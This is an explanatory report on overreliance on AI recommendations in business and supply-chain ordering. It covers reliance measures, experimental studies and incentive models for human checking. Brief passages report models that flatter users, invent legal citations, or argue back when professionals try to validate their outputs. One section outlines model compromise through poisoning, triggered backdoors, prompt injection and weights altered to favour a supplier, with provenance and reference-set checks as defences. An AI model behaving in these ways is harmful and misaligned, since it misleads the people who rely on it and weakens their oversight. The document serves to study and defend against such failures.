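# Overreliance on AI in business and supply-chain decisions: checks, monitoring and the detection of compromised models

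## How AI outputs enter business decisions

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, choose suppliers, set prices, analyse data and place orders. Much of this software makes recommendations rather than acting on its own. A recommendation is any output that proposes a decision, such as a forecast, an order quantity, a supplier ranking or a written judgement. A person approves, changes or rejects it before the company spends money. Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong. It can happen even with an excellent model, because no model is right every time and someone has to notice the errors.

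Checking each output carefully is not always enough. Checkers rely on what they have learned to expect from a particular model, and that experience is a much less reliable guide if an outsider has since tampered with the model. The subject therefore includes both how people come to accept wrong recommendations and how a company can tell whether its model is still the one it chose.

A forecasting model predicts future numbers from past ones. A language model produces text or code from a written request, so it can give a reason for an order along with the quantity. An agent is an AI system that acts as well as answers, so it might send the order to the supplier itself.

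### From sales data to purchase order

Restocking a supermarket involves every step from raw data to spending. In *Flowr*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) describe how staff at large chains do this work by hand and how AI agents could take it over. They built a proof of concept with a supermarket chain. Several of them work for consultancies or AI companies, which have an interest in whether AI agents can do this work.

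The first step is to gather data. When staff do this manually, they extract sales figures from the tills, typically every week or month, and review them alongside the seasonal calendar and the list of promotions. They also need to know how much stock the company already holds, but stock records can differ from physical counts because goods go missing or end up in the wrong place, and because people mistype. Suppose a company wants 600 units of a product available, its records show 250 on the shelf, and another 100 are on their way. It should order 600 − 250 − 100 = 250 units. If 100 of the units on record do not exist, it should order 350. A model that relies on the incorrect records will calculate 250 correctly but leave the company 100 units short.

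To work out an order quantity, the model needs the stock figure, a sales forecast, the supplier's lead time (the wait between order and delivery) and the supplier's minimum order. A forecast can miss a public holiday or a competitor's promotion, and in the manual version analysts allow for such events at their own discretion. In the agent version, one agent forecasts sales for each product in each shop and passes the result straight to the agents that monitor stock and draft orders. A bad forecast therefore leads to a bad draft order unless the supervising manager stops it first. Bandara and colleagues also put each agent's prompt to several language models and have another model merge the answers. This may well remove one model's odd reply, but it doesn't correct for the 100 missing units, because every model works from the same stock record.

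A planner may see far less on screen than the model worked from. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a simulated ordering task in which a language model receives, in each period, the stock on hand, the orders in transit, the latest arrivals and sales, the quantity suggested by a conventional ordering formula, and the average and spread of past demand. The model returns an order quantity, a full step-by-step analysis and a separate summary of one to three sentences for the human. Its instructions include flagging shipments that look overdue or lost, and a guess about a shipment can change the quantity considerably. A planner who reads only the summary will learn of that guess only if the summary mentions it. The model also writes notes for use in the next period, so a mistake in them can affect later orders.

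An AI system can recommend the right quantity but give a false reason for it, or give a true reason for a wrong quantity. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note this in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of 22 studies of how people use AI advice.

The planner then approves the recommendation or overrides it by changing or rejecting it. They may approve a bad order out of haste or through automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. They may also override a good order needlessly. Workload affects both mistakes. Bandara and colleagues have one manager supervise all six of their agents. That manager must review forecasts, purchase orders, delivery plans and alerts for a business that may deal with hundreds of suppliers.

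A purchase order can still go wrong after it is approved. Someone can send an old version, or the supplier can confirm only part of the quantity and nobody updates the plan. With AI agents, an order may also go out before it is approved. Bandara and colleagues promise that no supplier order goes ahead without a person's validation, but in their description, the ordering agent sends the draft to the manager and to the agent that contacts suppliers at the same time. Anyone building such a system has to make the software hold the order until the manager approves it, or the supplier may already have it by then.

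### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

Researchers who study the planner's decision often ask only whether the advice was right and whether the person took it, which gives four possible outcomes. Raees and Papangelis found this approach in ten of the 22 studies they reviewed.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
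| **Recommendation is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. A planner can avoid underreliance by approving every output, or overreliance by approving none, without judging any of them. Researchers study underreliance less, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on how people search for information with conversational AI, argues that it can do as much harm as overreliance.

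The table simplifies in two ways. First, it counts a planner as accepting a recommendation of 250 units even if she would have ordered 250 without the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this objection to accept-or-reject measures in general, and researchers have devised more detailed measures that record what the person thought before seeing the advice. Second, the table ignores order quantities. If the software recommends 900 units, the right number is 500 and the planner orders 700, she counts as rejecting wrong advice but still buys 200 units too many.

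In an invented example, a distributor's software makes 1,000 order recommendations a week. Of these, 20 (2%) are seriously wrong, and the distributor loses $5,000 on each error it acts on. With no checking, the errors would cost $100,000 a week. If planners catch 40% of them, or 8, the remaining 12 cost $60,000 a week, or a little over $3 million a year.

Unlike the errors in the example, real errors vary in cost and in how easy they are to spot. The example still shows why the benefit of good checking is hard to see in the totals. A planner who approved all 1,000 recommendations unread would be right 980 times. Catching 8 errors raises the share of good decisions only from 98% to 98.8%, yet it saves $40,000 a week. Correct recommendations also far outnumber wrong ones, so a planner who needlessly overrode one correct recommendation in fifty would make about 20 bad changes a week, as many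 as the software's own errors.

### Three causes of one bad order

Suppose the distributor receives 900 cases of paper cups when it needed 500.

A company may accept a wrong output from its software. For example, if some sales went into the system twice, the software might recommend an order of 900 units, and the planner might approve it even though the sales history on the same screen never rose above 550. This is overreliance, and a better check at approval would catch the error.

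A planner can also misread a sound output. The software gave a range for next month's sales with 900 at the top, a level that demand should very rarely exceed, and a planner with no training in statistics mistook the top figure for the amount to buy. The table does not cover this case, because the forecast was right but the planner acted on a misreading of it. Telling her to be more sceptical would not help much, because she cannot judge the figure. Either the tool has to present it differently or someone else has to interpret it.

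The remaining possibility is that someone altered the model so that it inflates orders for one supplier's goods. An alert planner may stop the order for cups, but the model will keep inflating other orders until somebody finds the change. An unauthorised change to a model, its data, its software or its instructions is called a compromise. The change may be in the weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. A company that starts from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, has to trust whoever last handled the file. Attackers can also corrupt training or reference data (poisoning), plant hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger (a backdoor), or place text in a document or message so that a language model treats it as an instruction (prompt injection).

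Warehouse staff might not see any of this as sabotage. Drift, a change in a model's inputs or accuracy because the world or the data has changed, can produce the same surplus of cups without tampering. Provenance records, which show where a model or dataset came from and who changed it, help a company tell drift from compromise. So does a reference set, a fixed set of test cases with known answers that staff run repeatedly to see whether the model has changed.

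### What companies report in 2026

In a January 2026 survey of 514 leaders in retail, manufacturing, wholesale and supply chains, 54% wanted AI to recommend decisions and humans to finalise them, while 10% would trust AI to make fully independent decisions. 67% said their confidence in using AI for supply-chain decisions had risen since the year before. Researchscape ran the survey for RELEX Solutions, which sells AI planning software, and SupplyChainBrain's *AI Moves Into Core Supply Chain Decisions* reports the main results. The reported figure of 47% for AI in inventory and supply optimisation combines companies that already use it with companies that only plan to.

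RELEX's *Supply chain AI in 2026* (2026) adds that just 3% had lost confidence, 32% were actively investing in and scaling up AI, and 15% had no plans to adopt any. The company suspects that some of the 15% use AI without realising it, which makes any count of users unreliable. The article also describes the 10% result in two quite different ways, once as trusting AI with critical decisions without human review and once as being comfortable with AI making some decisions alone. Its author, a product director at RELEX, argues that human approval is a middle step and that the real returns will come with automation, a view in which his employer has an obvious interest.

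According to Abasto's *RELEX Report*, the results are weighted by each country's gross domestic product. This corrects for the mix of countries but not for which managers chose to answer. Managers' confidence also does not show that anyone checks well. Raees and Papangelis conclude that measures of trust do not reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. Managers may be more confident because the software has improved or because they have stopped looking closely, and the 67% figure is consistent with either explanation. A preference for human approval also does not show that people read what they approve.

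Official statistics suggest much lower use overall. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, which draws on data from the EU statistics office Eurostat, puts the share of EU businesses using AI at 20% in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. In transport and storage, the share was generally below 12%. These figures do not contradict the RELEX survey, because they are older and cover companies across the economy, while RELEX asked 514 supply-chain leaders about their views and plans. They are, however, a reason not to treat those leaders' answers as typical of ordinary firms.

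Daily use of AI seems to be normal among British executives, at least those who answer surveys about it. Decision Marketing's *British bosses now ask AI whether they should use AI* reports on a survey of 200 UK executives for Confluent, a data-software company. In the survey, 62% said they use AI to make most of their decisions, and 70% said they second-guess their own judgement when it conflicts with an AI recommendation. Such second-guessing is sensible if the AI is right.

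ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports a survey by GWI, a market-research company that sells data on consumers. In the survey, 81% of UK business leaders said they use AI every day, and 56% said they had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Just under four in ten reported internal rework as a result, and 36% reported delayed decisions. Only 29% said they verify AI outputs most of the time. GWI's chief executive concludes that companies need fresh evidence from real people, which is roughly what GWI sells. ITPro doesn't give the sample size or explain how GWI found its respondents.

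The 56% is a share of leaders rather than of decisions, so even with a perfect sample it would not be an error rate. A leader who made one such decision in a thousand counts the same as one who makes them weekly. The figure leaves out errors that respondents never discovered. It may also include forecasts that turned out wrong but were the best available, since people looking back may well count those as AI mistakes. It also combines leaders who ignored contrary evidence, leaders who misread a sound chart and leaders whose tool somebody had altered. A real distributor that wanted its own versions of the 2% and the 40% would have to calculate them from a sample of past recommendations.

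## Why people accept wrong recommendations

People who accept a wrong recommendation usually do not intend to hand over the decision. To find out why they accept it, researchers first need a way to measure how much advice changes people's judgments.

### How researchers measure reliance

When the advice is a number, such as an order quantity, a common measure is the weight of advice. It is the fraction of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person moves after seeing it:

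weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a planner expects to need 400 cases of paper cups, the software recommends 600, and she orders 550. Her weight of advice is (550 − 400) / (600 − 400) = 0.75. A planner who ignores the software scores 0, and one who copies it scores 1. The score is below 0 if she moves away from the advice and above 1 if she overshoots it. It is undefined if her first estimate equals the advice.

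A weight of 0.75 does not show whether she was right to change her estimate. If the distributor turns out to need 580 cases, the advice cut her error from 180 cases to 30, but if it needs 420, the advice raised her error from 20 to 130.

Giving AI advice a high weight is often sensible. If the planner's errors and the software's are independent, and neither tends to guess high or low, the best weighted average of their estimates gives the advice a weight of h² / (h² + a²), where h and a are the typical sizes of the human's and the AI's errors. A planner who is typically off by 100 cases, using software that is typically off by 50, should give the advice a weight of 10,000 / 12,500 = 0.8. She is overrelying on the software when she gives the same weight to a recommendation that is plainly wrong.

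For choices with a right and a wrong answer, about ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use two measures based on the answer a person gives before seeing the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of people's initially wrong answers that they changed to match the advice when the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of their initially right answers that they kept when the advice was wrong. Neither measure counts cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start.

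*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) shows why both measures matter. Participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, and could then switch. Among people with no experience of AI who got the explanation as text, 76.7% switched when they had been wrong and the AI was right, but 73.3% also switched when they had been right and the AI was wrong, so their relative self-reliance was only 26.7%. The paper reports these figures without a statistical test. If the AI were usually right, overall accuracy, which 16 of the 22 studies report, would hide this tendency to follow it even when it was wrong.

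### Saved effort

Checking takes time, and most checks of a good tool find nothing. In the earlier example of a distributor, checking saves an average of $40 per order, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. But planners catch only 8 errors in 1,000 orders, so 124 of every 125 checks find nothing.

In the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua builds a formal model of this. A recruiter has to decide whether a job candidate is good. An algorithm gives her a score between 0 and 1, which she uses to work out the probability that the candidate is good. She can also investigate the candidate herself. In the model, this always reveals the truth but takes effort C, measured on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. She investigates only if her risk of being wrong otherwise is at least C.

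Suppose half of all candidates are good, C is 0.1 and the algorithm gives this candidate a score of 0.8. The probability that he is good is 0.8^(a−1) / (0.8^(a−1) + 0.2^(a−1)), where a is the algorithm's precision. With a = 2 this is 80%. The 20% risk of error is greater than C, so she investigates and always gets the decision right. With a = 4 the probability is 98.5%, so she accepts the algorithm's recommendation and is wrong 1.5% of the time. The more precise algorithm makes the final decision slightly worse because she stops checking. This result depends heavily on the assumption that her investigation never fails, which Dell'Acqua made to keep the mathematics simple.

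He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, hired through a freelance platform to review 44 applications each for a software job. They judged only the applicants' mathematical ability. He could mark their answers because he had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' maths. Each recruiter was randomly given an algorithm that was right in over 99%, about 85% or about 75% of cases, or no algorithm, and recruiters knew how accurate theirs was. They earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They practised on 12 applications with feedback. The main analysis covers the other 32 and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

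Recruiters adjusted their effort to the algorithm they were given. Those with the 85% algorithm followed it about 74% of the time and spent roughly 20 seconds on each application, about as long as recruiters with no algorithm. Those with the 75% algorithm followed it about 53% of the time and spent nine or ten seconds longer on each application.

Recruiters with no algorithm made the right choice 72.3% of the time. The 85%-accurate algorithm added about 2 percentage points and the 75%-accurate one about 3, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). Recruiters using the weaker algorithm did about 0.2 points better on a ten-point score that also included their confidence, but even that result was borderline (p of 0.05 to 0.06). HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary from Harvard Business School, overstates these results by calling them "clear and striking".

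The recruiters given the algorithm that was 85% accurate were right only about 74% of the time. They would have done far better by always following its advice, so on average they lost more by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people pay less attention to a better tool, but weak evidence that companies would gain from using a worse one. It also tested conventional prediction algorithms rather than language models.

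People also weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of a mistake. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people were less likely to overrely on AI when the right answer mattered, such as when writing an email to a boss, than when little depended on it, such as when judging the tone of a tweet. More recent work examines how time pressure and incentives affect people's willingness to let language models reason for them. Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026) describes this habit.

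### Anchoring, fluent text and past success

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to stay close to the first number a person sees. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. A software forecast usually contains real information, so it is probably even harder to put aside than the number on the wheel, which was obviously irrelevant.

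Anchoring may explain why the planner in the earlier example cut the recommended 900 units only to 700. Nobody can calculate her weight of advice, because she never wrote down a first estimate. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made their own decision before they saw the advice. A planner who opens a draft order sees the software's number first, so those studies may understate how strongly that number influences her.

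A language model can present a wrong recommendation in persuasive text. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* lists features that make a model sound like an expert, including citations, structured answers, assertive phrasing and a confident tone. Detail in a human analyst's report is some evidence of work, because it took time and knowledge to produce, but a model can produce the same detail about something it has invented. The paper mentions lawyers who unknowingly cited six non-existent cases, supplied by a language model, in a court brief.

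Busy people are probably more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a paper on how companies develop and select new ideas, argues that evaluators mistake polish for quality, and that a heavy workload makes them rely more on signs such as fluency. Asking the model about its answer may not help either. The HBS AI Institute describes research in which professionals tried to validate a model's outputs and the model pushed back and tried to persuade them. Models also tend to agree with their users, so a planner who says they want a large order may get a well-written case for it.

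Past success is a better reason to trust a tool, but people can easily overestimate what it proves. Suppose the software gets 30 orders right in a row. If 2% of its recommendations are seriously wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in 30 orders is 0.98^30, or about 55%. Even if 5% are wrong, the chance is still about 21%. A planner therefore cannot conclude from 30 good orders that it is safe to approve the software's recommendations without reading them. Those orders are even weaker evidence if they all came from ordinary weeks and the next order is for a promotion.

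### Tasks that are hard to judge

According to Raees and Papangelis, people who lack expertise in a task tend to rely more on AI advice, especially as the task becomes more complex. People have difficulty spotting mistakes in a calculation they couldn't do themselves. Of the 22 studies, 20 used novices, often crowd workers, so the results may not apply to a buyer with 15 years' experience.

Experts can be misled too, as a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group showed. Researchers gave 758 of the firm's consultants business tasks to do with or without GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. On tasks that suited GPT-4, the consultants who used it worked faster and produced better work. The researchers also designed a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, in which consultants advised a fictional company on which of its brands to back. The figures in a spreadsheet were misleading unless the consultants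 also used notes from interviews.

About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with GPT-4. On average, the AI users were about 19 percentage points less likely to be right, which BCG reported as a relative drop of 23%. The group that had received a short introduction to using GPT-4 did worst. The task looked no harder for a language model than the tasks GPT-4 did well, so the consultants had little warning that they should distrust it here.

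*Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, according to the HBS AI Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), but the results are for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Newer models can do much that GPT-4 could not, and the study's task may no longer be difficult for them. A company therefore cannot use the 23% to estimate how often its staff will go wrong with a current model. The more lasting concern is that a tool's good work on one task can hide its weakness on another that looks similar.

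Forecasts are especially hard to judge, because nobody knows the right answer yet. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, writing in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, described an exercise in which about 300 executives looked at Nvidia's recent share price and forecast what it would be a month later. Some then consulted ChatGPT while others discussed the question with their peers, and everyone made a second forecast. Those who had used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, while those who had talked to their peers became more cautious. The ChatGPT users' second forecasts were also worse than those of the discussion group.

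ChatGPT may have had this effect because it can give a detailed argument for a continued rise, whereas a colleague may simply say that she has no idea. But the exercise covered one stock and looked one month ahead, and the same optimism could have made the ChatGPT users look better if the stock had jumped unexpectedly. The increase in confidence is more worrying than the forecasting errors, because share prices are so unpredictable over a month that neither group had good grounds for confidence.

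### Do explanations help?

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on whether explanations help people catch errors by giving them something to check. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations, all real entries to a social-impact competition. Some evaluators worked alone, some got a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and a third group got the recommendation with a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations than those working alone, particularly when it recommended rejection.

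In this 2025 version, both groups with AI made better decisions than the evaluators who worked alone. The rationales made people comply more often but did not improve their decisions. In the 2026 version, however, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale, according to *Innovating with Generative AI*. Evaluators who got rationales spent less effort on the entries and were less likely to override the AI when doing so would have improved the decision, especially in borderline cases. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the paper's term for these lost corrections, "productive overrides".

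The two versions report different results on whether AI with rationales works better than no AI, so that comparison may depend on how the researchers analysed the data. In both, rationales made people follow the AI more often but worked no better than recommendations alone. The researchers counted a decision as wrong if it conflicted with the judgement of an independent expert panel, so some "errors" could be entries on which reasonable people differ. Order quantities are easier to judge because the company eventually learns how much it sold.

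Other recent experiments found weaker effects. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model made people rely somewhat more on AI predictions but did not substantially change their accuracy, however persuasive the text was. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), researchers tracked participants' eyes while they considered AI advice on a shift plan. With an explanation on screen, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the plan, so reading replaced some of the checking. Neither their confidence nor the number of suggestions they accepted changed significantly.

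Explanations can also help. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that they raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, which would take someone who is right 70% of the time to about 73%. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from no improvement to 33% higher odds, and the paper cautions that the result does not show people getting better at telling right advice from wrong. However, explanations did not measurably reduce people's corrections of wrong advice, so they do not always suppress useful overrides.

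In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found a clearer benefit from explanations in experiments where people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. On hard mazes, explanations reduced overreliance because checking whether a marked route hit a wall was much quicker than finding a route unaided. On easier mazes, explanations saved little effort and made little difference to overreliance. Raees and Papangelis list deductive explanations, which argue from a rule to the particular case, among the methods that helped people rely on AI appropriately. Explanations that showed similar examples or the most influential inputs had no effect.

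An explanation is most likely to reduce overreliance when checking it takes less work than doing the task. A planner can verify almost nothing in "Demand is building across the region." If the explanation is "This order assumes that 300 cases were sold on 4 March," she can check one entry in the sales records to see whether somebody typed the sale twice. The explanation also has to reflect how the software reached its number, or she may check a statement that is accurate but unrelated to the error.

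### Why people also reject good algorithms

In experiments reported in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. People seemed to lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who had made the same mistake. In later experiments, the researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

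Distrust can be useful if it makes people check. In Dell'Acqua's model, someone who underestimates an algorithm never makes worse decisions, because investigating always reveals the right answer. That was not true for the recruiters he studied. Those with the near-perfect algorithm knew that it was right in more than 99% of cases, but still overrode it about 15% of the time, and nearly all those overrides were mistakes. The algorithm raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points for recruiters with a lot of experience in the field and by about 17 for those with less. Experience seems to have made recruiters more willing to trust their own judgement even where it was worse than the algorithm's.

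People are more likely to accept advice when they cannot do the task themselves, are short of time, and would not find out about a mistake until much later, if at all. They are more likely to reject it when they have seen the tool fail, feel confident in their own skill and have no way to adjust the output. Demand planners regularly see forecasts turn out wrong, so they have plenty of reasons to override them.

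The same planner can reject sound recommendations and accept wrong ones. If the software once recommended 9,000 cases of cups instead of 900, she will probably remember it and may reject sound recommendations for cups for months. Meanwhile, she may approve an order for 900 lids when the company needs 500, because 900 looks like an ordinary number. Aversion is a response to errors that people notice, so it offers little protection against errors that look normal.

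## How pay, blame and job design weaken checking

A planner may suspect that 900 cases of lids is too many and approve the order anyway. She isn't paid for the time it takes to check, and her manager may blame her if she overrides the software and the lids run out. A company can therefore overrely on AI even when its staff have doubts, because approving the recommendation is often safer for them.

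### Why better AI makes checking more expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that the more reliable an AI system becomes, the more a company has to pay people to check it. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary staff produced with the help of generative AI, explains that modern AI tools fail rarely but unpredictably, so a company has to pay for many checks that find nothing.

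A simplified case illustrates the problem, though it is not Bastani and Cachon's own model. A check costs a worker c in time and effort and always catches an error, which occurs with probability p. The company cannot see whether she checked. The only reward it can offer is a bonus w, which it pays when the decision turns out well. If she checks, she always gets the bonus and is left with w − c. If she doesn't, she gets it whenever the AI happens to be right, so she can expect (1 − p)w. She checks only if

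w − c ≥ (1 − p)w, which simplifies to w ≥ c / p.

In the earlier example, 2% of the distributor's recommendations were seriously wrong and each error cost $5,000. If a check costs the planner $5 of effort, the bonus has to be at least 5 / 0.02 = $250 to make checking worthwhile for the planner. The check itself is well worth the effort, because it avoids an expected loss of 0.02 × 5,000 = $100. But a planner who checks everything earns the bonus on every order, so the distributor would pay $250,000 a week to save $100,000 and does better by letting the errors through.

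| AI error rate | Bonus needed per order | Loss avoided per order |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | $500 |
| 5% | $100 | $250 |
| 2% | $250 | $100 |
| 0.5% | $1,000 | $25 |

With these numbers, the bonus costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 3.2%. Checking is worth the $5 of effort as long as the error rate is at least 0.1%. Between those two rates, the company loses money because nobody checks, but it would lose more by paying this bonus.

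According to Wharton's summary, a rational company may respond by limiting or delaying its use of advanced AI, by relying on the AI entirely and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. In the table, the last option is cheaper for the distributor than leaving more reliable software unchecked. Software that is wrong 10% of the time costs it $50 an order in bonuses, and planners catch every error. Software that is wrong 2% of the time and goes unchecked costs it $100 an order. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) had already shown in a formal model that a company may invest less in AI reliability if it wants effort from its staff. In practice, people miss errors, so a less reliable tool may not save money.

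### Other ways to pay for checking

The $250 bonus assumes, among other things, that the company cannot recover the money by cutting basic pay. Cutting basic pay by $245 an order would reduce the company's cost of checking to $5 an order, but a planner who handles hundreds of orders a week doesn't earn $245 per order. The bonus also assumes that the planner cares only about money and effort. Many people check because they take pride in their work or fear losing their jobs, so a real company would probably get some checking without a bonus.

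Pooling pay over many decisions makes a large difference. Suppose the distributor pays a bonus only if all 100 orders in a batch turn out well. A planner who checks nothing has about a 13% chance (0.98^100) of getting it. A bonus of about $576, or less than $6 an order, is then enough to make checking the whole batch worthwhile.

That figure assumes that checks catch every error. If they catch only 40% of errors, as in the earlier example, a planner who checks every order will still lose the bonus about 70% of the time. The bonus has to rise to about $3,000, and she may well prefer a job with steadier pay. She also has no financial reason to keep checking once she learns that a bad order has slipped through.

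The distributor could instead pay for each error caught. The planner still needs $250 per error, because she finds an error in only one of every fifty checks. But the distributor now pays the bonus on 20 orders a week instead of 1,000, so it spends $5,000 to save $100,000. It is hard, though, to decide what counts as an error. If she cuts an order from 900 cases to 500, the distributor can compare both figures with later sales. If she rejects a supplier, the distributor may never find out how that supplier would have performed. Paying per error also gives her a reason to report errors that don't exist.

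In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general result for pay schemes based only on whether the final answers are correct. The result covers fixed rewards for each correct answer, random spot checks, pooled bonuses and comparisons with other reviewers. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Yin and colleagues treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case.

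More complicated rules may cost less, but for a given set of tasks and a worker who is indifferent to risk, the payment still has to grow at least in proportion to log(1/p), where p is the error rate. If p falls from 2% to 0.02%, 1/p grows a hundredfold while log(1/p) slightly more than doubles. This is a minimum, and a particular scheme can cost much more. For the batch of 100 orders, an error rate of 0.02% pushes the necessary bonus back up to about $250 an order, even if checks catch every error. A company can avoid this growth by planting errors and rewarding people for catching them, because it then decides how often there is an error to find.

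*Delegation and Verification under AI* models workers who weigh their own effort against a standard based on outcomes, and finds that tiny differences in how well they can verify an output can lead to sharply different behaviour. In the distributor's case, a bonus of $250 an order is just enough to make checking worthwhile for a planner who catches every error. A colleague who catches 95% of errors gains $4.75 from a check that costs her $5, so she stops checking altogether. She may have judged the odds correctly, so training her to recognise automation bias wouldn't change her decision.

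### Deciding what people should check

Checking costs much less when people know where the errors are likely to be. If all 20 of the distributor's weekly errors fell among 100 orders for promotions, the error rate for those orders would be 20% and the necessary bonus would be $25. The distributor would pay $2,500 a week, and nobody would need to check the other 900 orders. Wharton's summary therefore recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others.

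In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon calls knowing when to let AI take a task a "third skill", beyond reviewing AI output and fixing it. He also recommends making inspection quicker and easier. If a clearer screen cut the cost of a check from $5 to $1, the bonus in the original scheme would fall from $250 to $50, less than the $100 each check saves.

The online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) supports dividing the work this way. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident. They also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the predictions added almost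 nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases.

For a company, such a policy is only as reliable as the software's confidence scores. A forecasting model that has counted some sales twice may give a high confidence score to an order that is far too large. A model that somebody has altered to favour one supplier may do the same, and under this policy no planner would see its orders.

Checking less can be a sensible use of time. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides limited time among projects. If she judges the AI's ability correctly, a better system lets her spend less time on each project and complete more of them, so total output rises. If she overrates the AI, she puts in too little effort, and a better system can reduce total output over some range. If she underrates it, output still rises, but more slowly.

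In this model, a company gains by correcting staff who overrate the AI but may not gain by correcting those who underrate it, because their extra care can be useful. Qi and Wang also discuss a 2025 analysis by Lu and Tomlin, in which managers given an AI demand forecast may put less effort into forecasting. That could hurt the company if a manager would otherwise have learned something the sales data doesn't contain, such as a large customer's plan to close a site.

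Staff may also struggle to learn how good the software is. Qi and Wang cite a 2026 model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never discover whether it is better than they are, partly because of how they choose what to verify. For example, a planner who investigates only the orders that look strange learns little about errors in orders that look normal.

### Blame for overriding the software

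Hossein Nikpayam, Mirko Kremer and Francis de Véricourt ran a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers could follow a model's recommendation or use their own judgement (ResponseSource, *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice*). Managers then set their bonuses. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) reports that managers paid smaller bonuses to people who departed from the AI's advice, even when doing so led to better decisions.

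TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* reports that researchers concluded fear of punishment makes employees rely too much on AI and ignore their own expertise. For example, suppose a planner loses $100 of her bonus if she follows a bad recommendation and $300 if she overrides a good one. She can expect to lose less by overriding only when she thinks the recommendation is more than 75% likely to be wrong. If her manager also takes away $50 for an override that turns out to be right, the threshold rises to about 86%, so she would approve an order even if she thought it was 80% likely to be wrong.

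The experiment is better evidence that managers can discourage sound overrides than of how often they do so in real companies. A laboratory bonus is a rough substitute for a career, and a manager who has worked with a planner for years may know that the planner's overrides are usually good.

Concern about other people's opinions can also lead people to reject AI advice. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, found in an online experiment that people disregarded AI advice and performed worse because they worried about how others would see them, even though no money depended on others' opinions. A planner might reject good advice to show that she can do the job herself, then accept bad advice when her manager starts asking her to justify every override. Managers can reduce the second problem by also reviewing some accepted orders. If they review only overrides,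 a planner can avoid scrutiny by approving everything.

### AI "employees" on the organisation chart

What a company calls its software may affect who feels responsible for checking it. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. Wiles's co-authors work at Boston Consulting Group's research institute. In a second session, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check.

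Each manager had 20 minutes to review five documents that contained deliberate errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. The researchers randomly varied only what they told managers about the author. Some managers read that they themselves had drafted the documents with an AI tool. The others read that the author was an employee who reported to them, either an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

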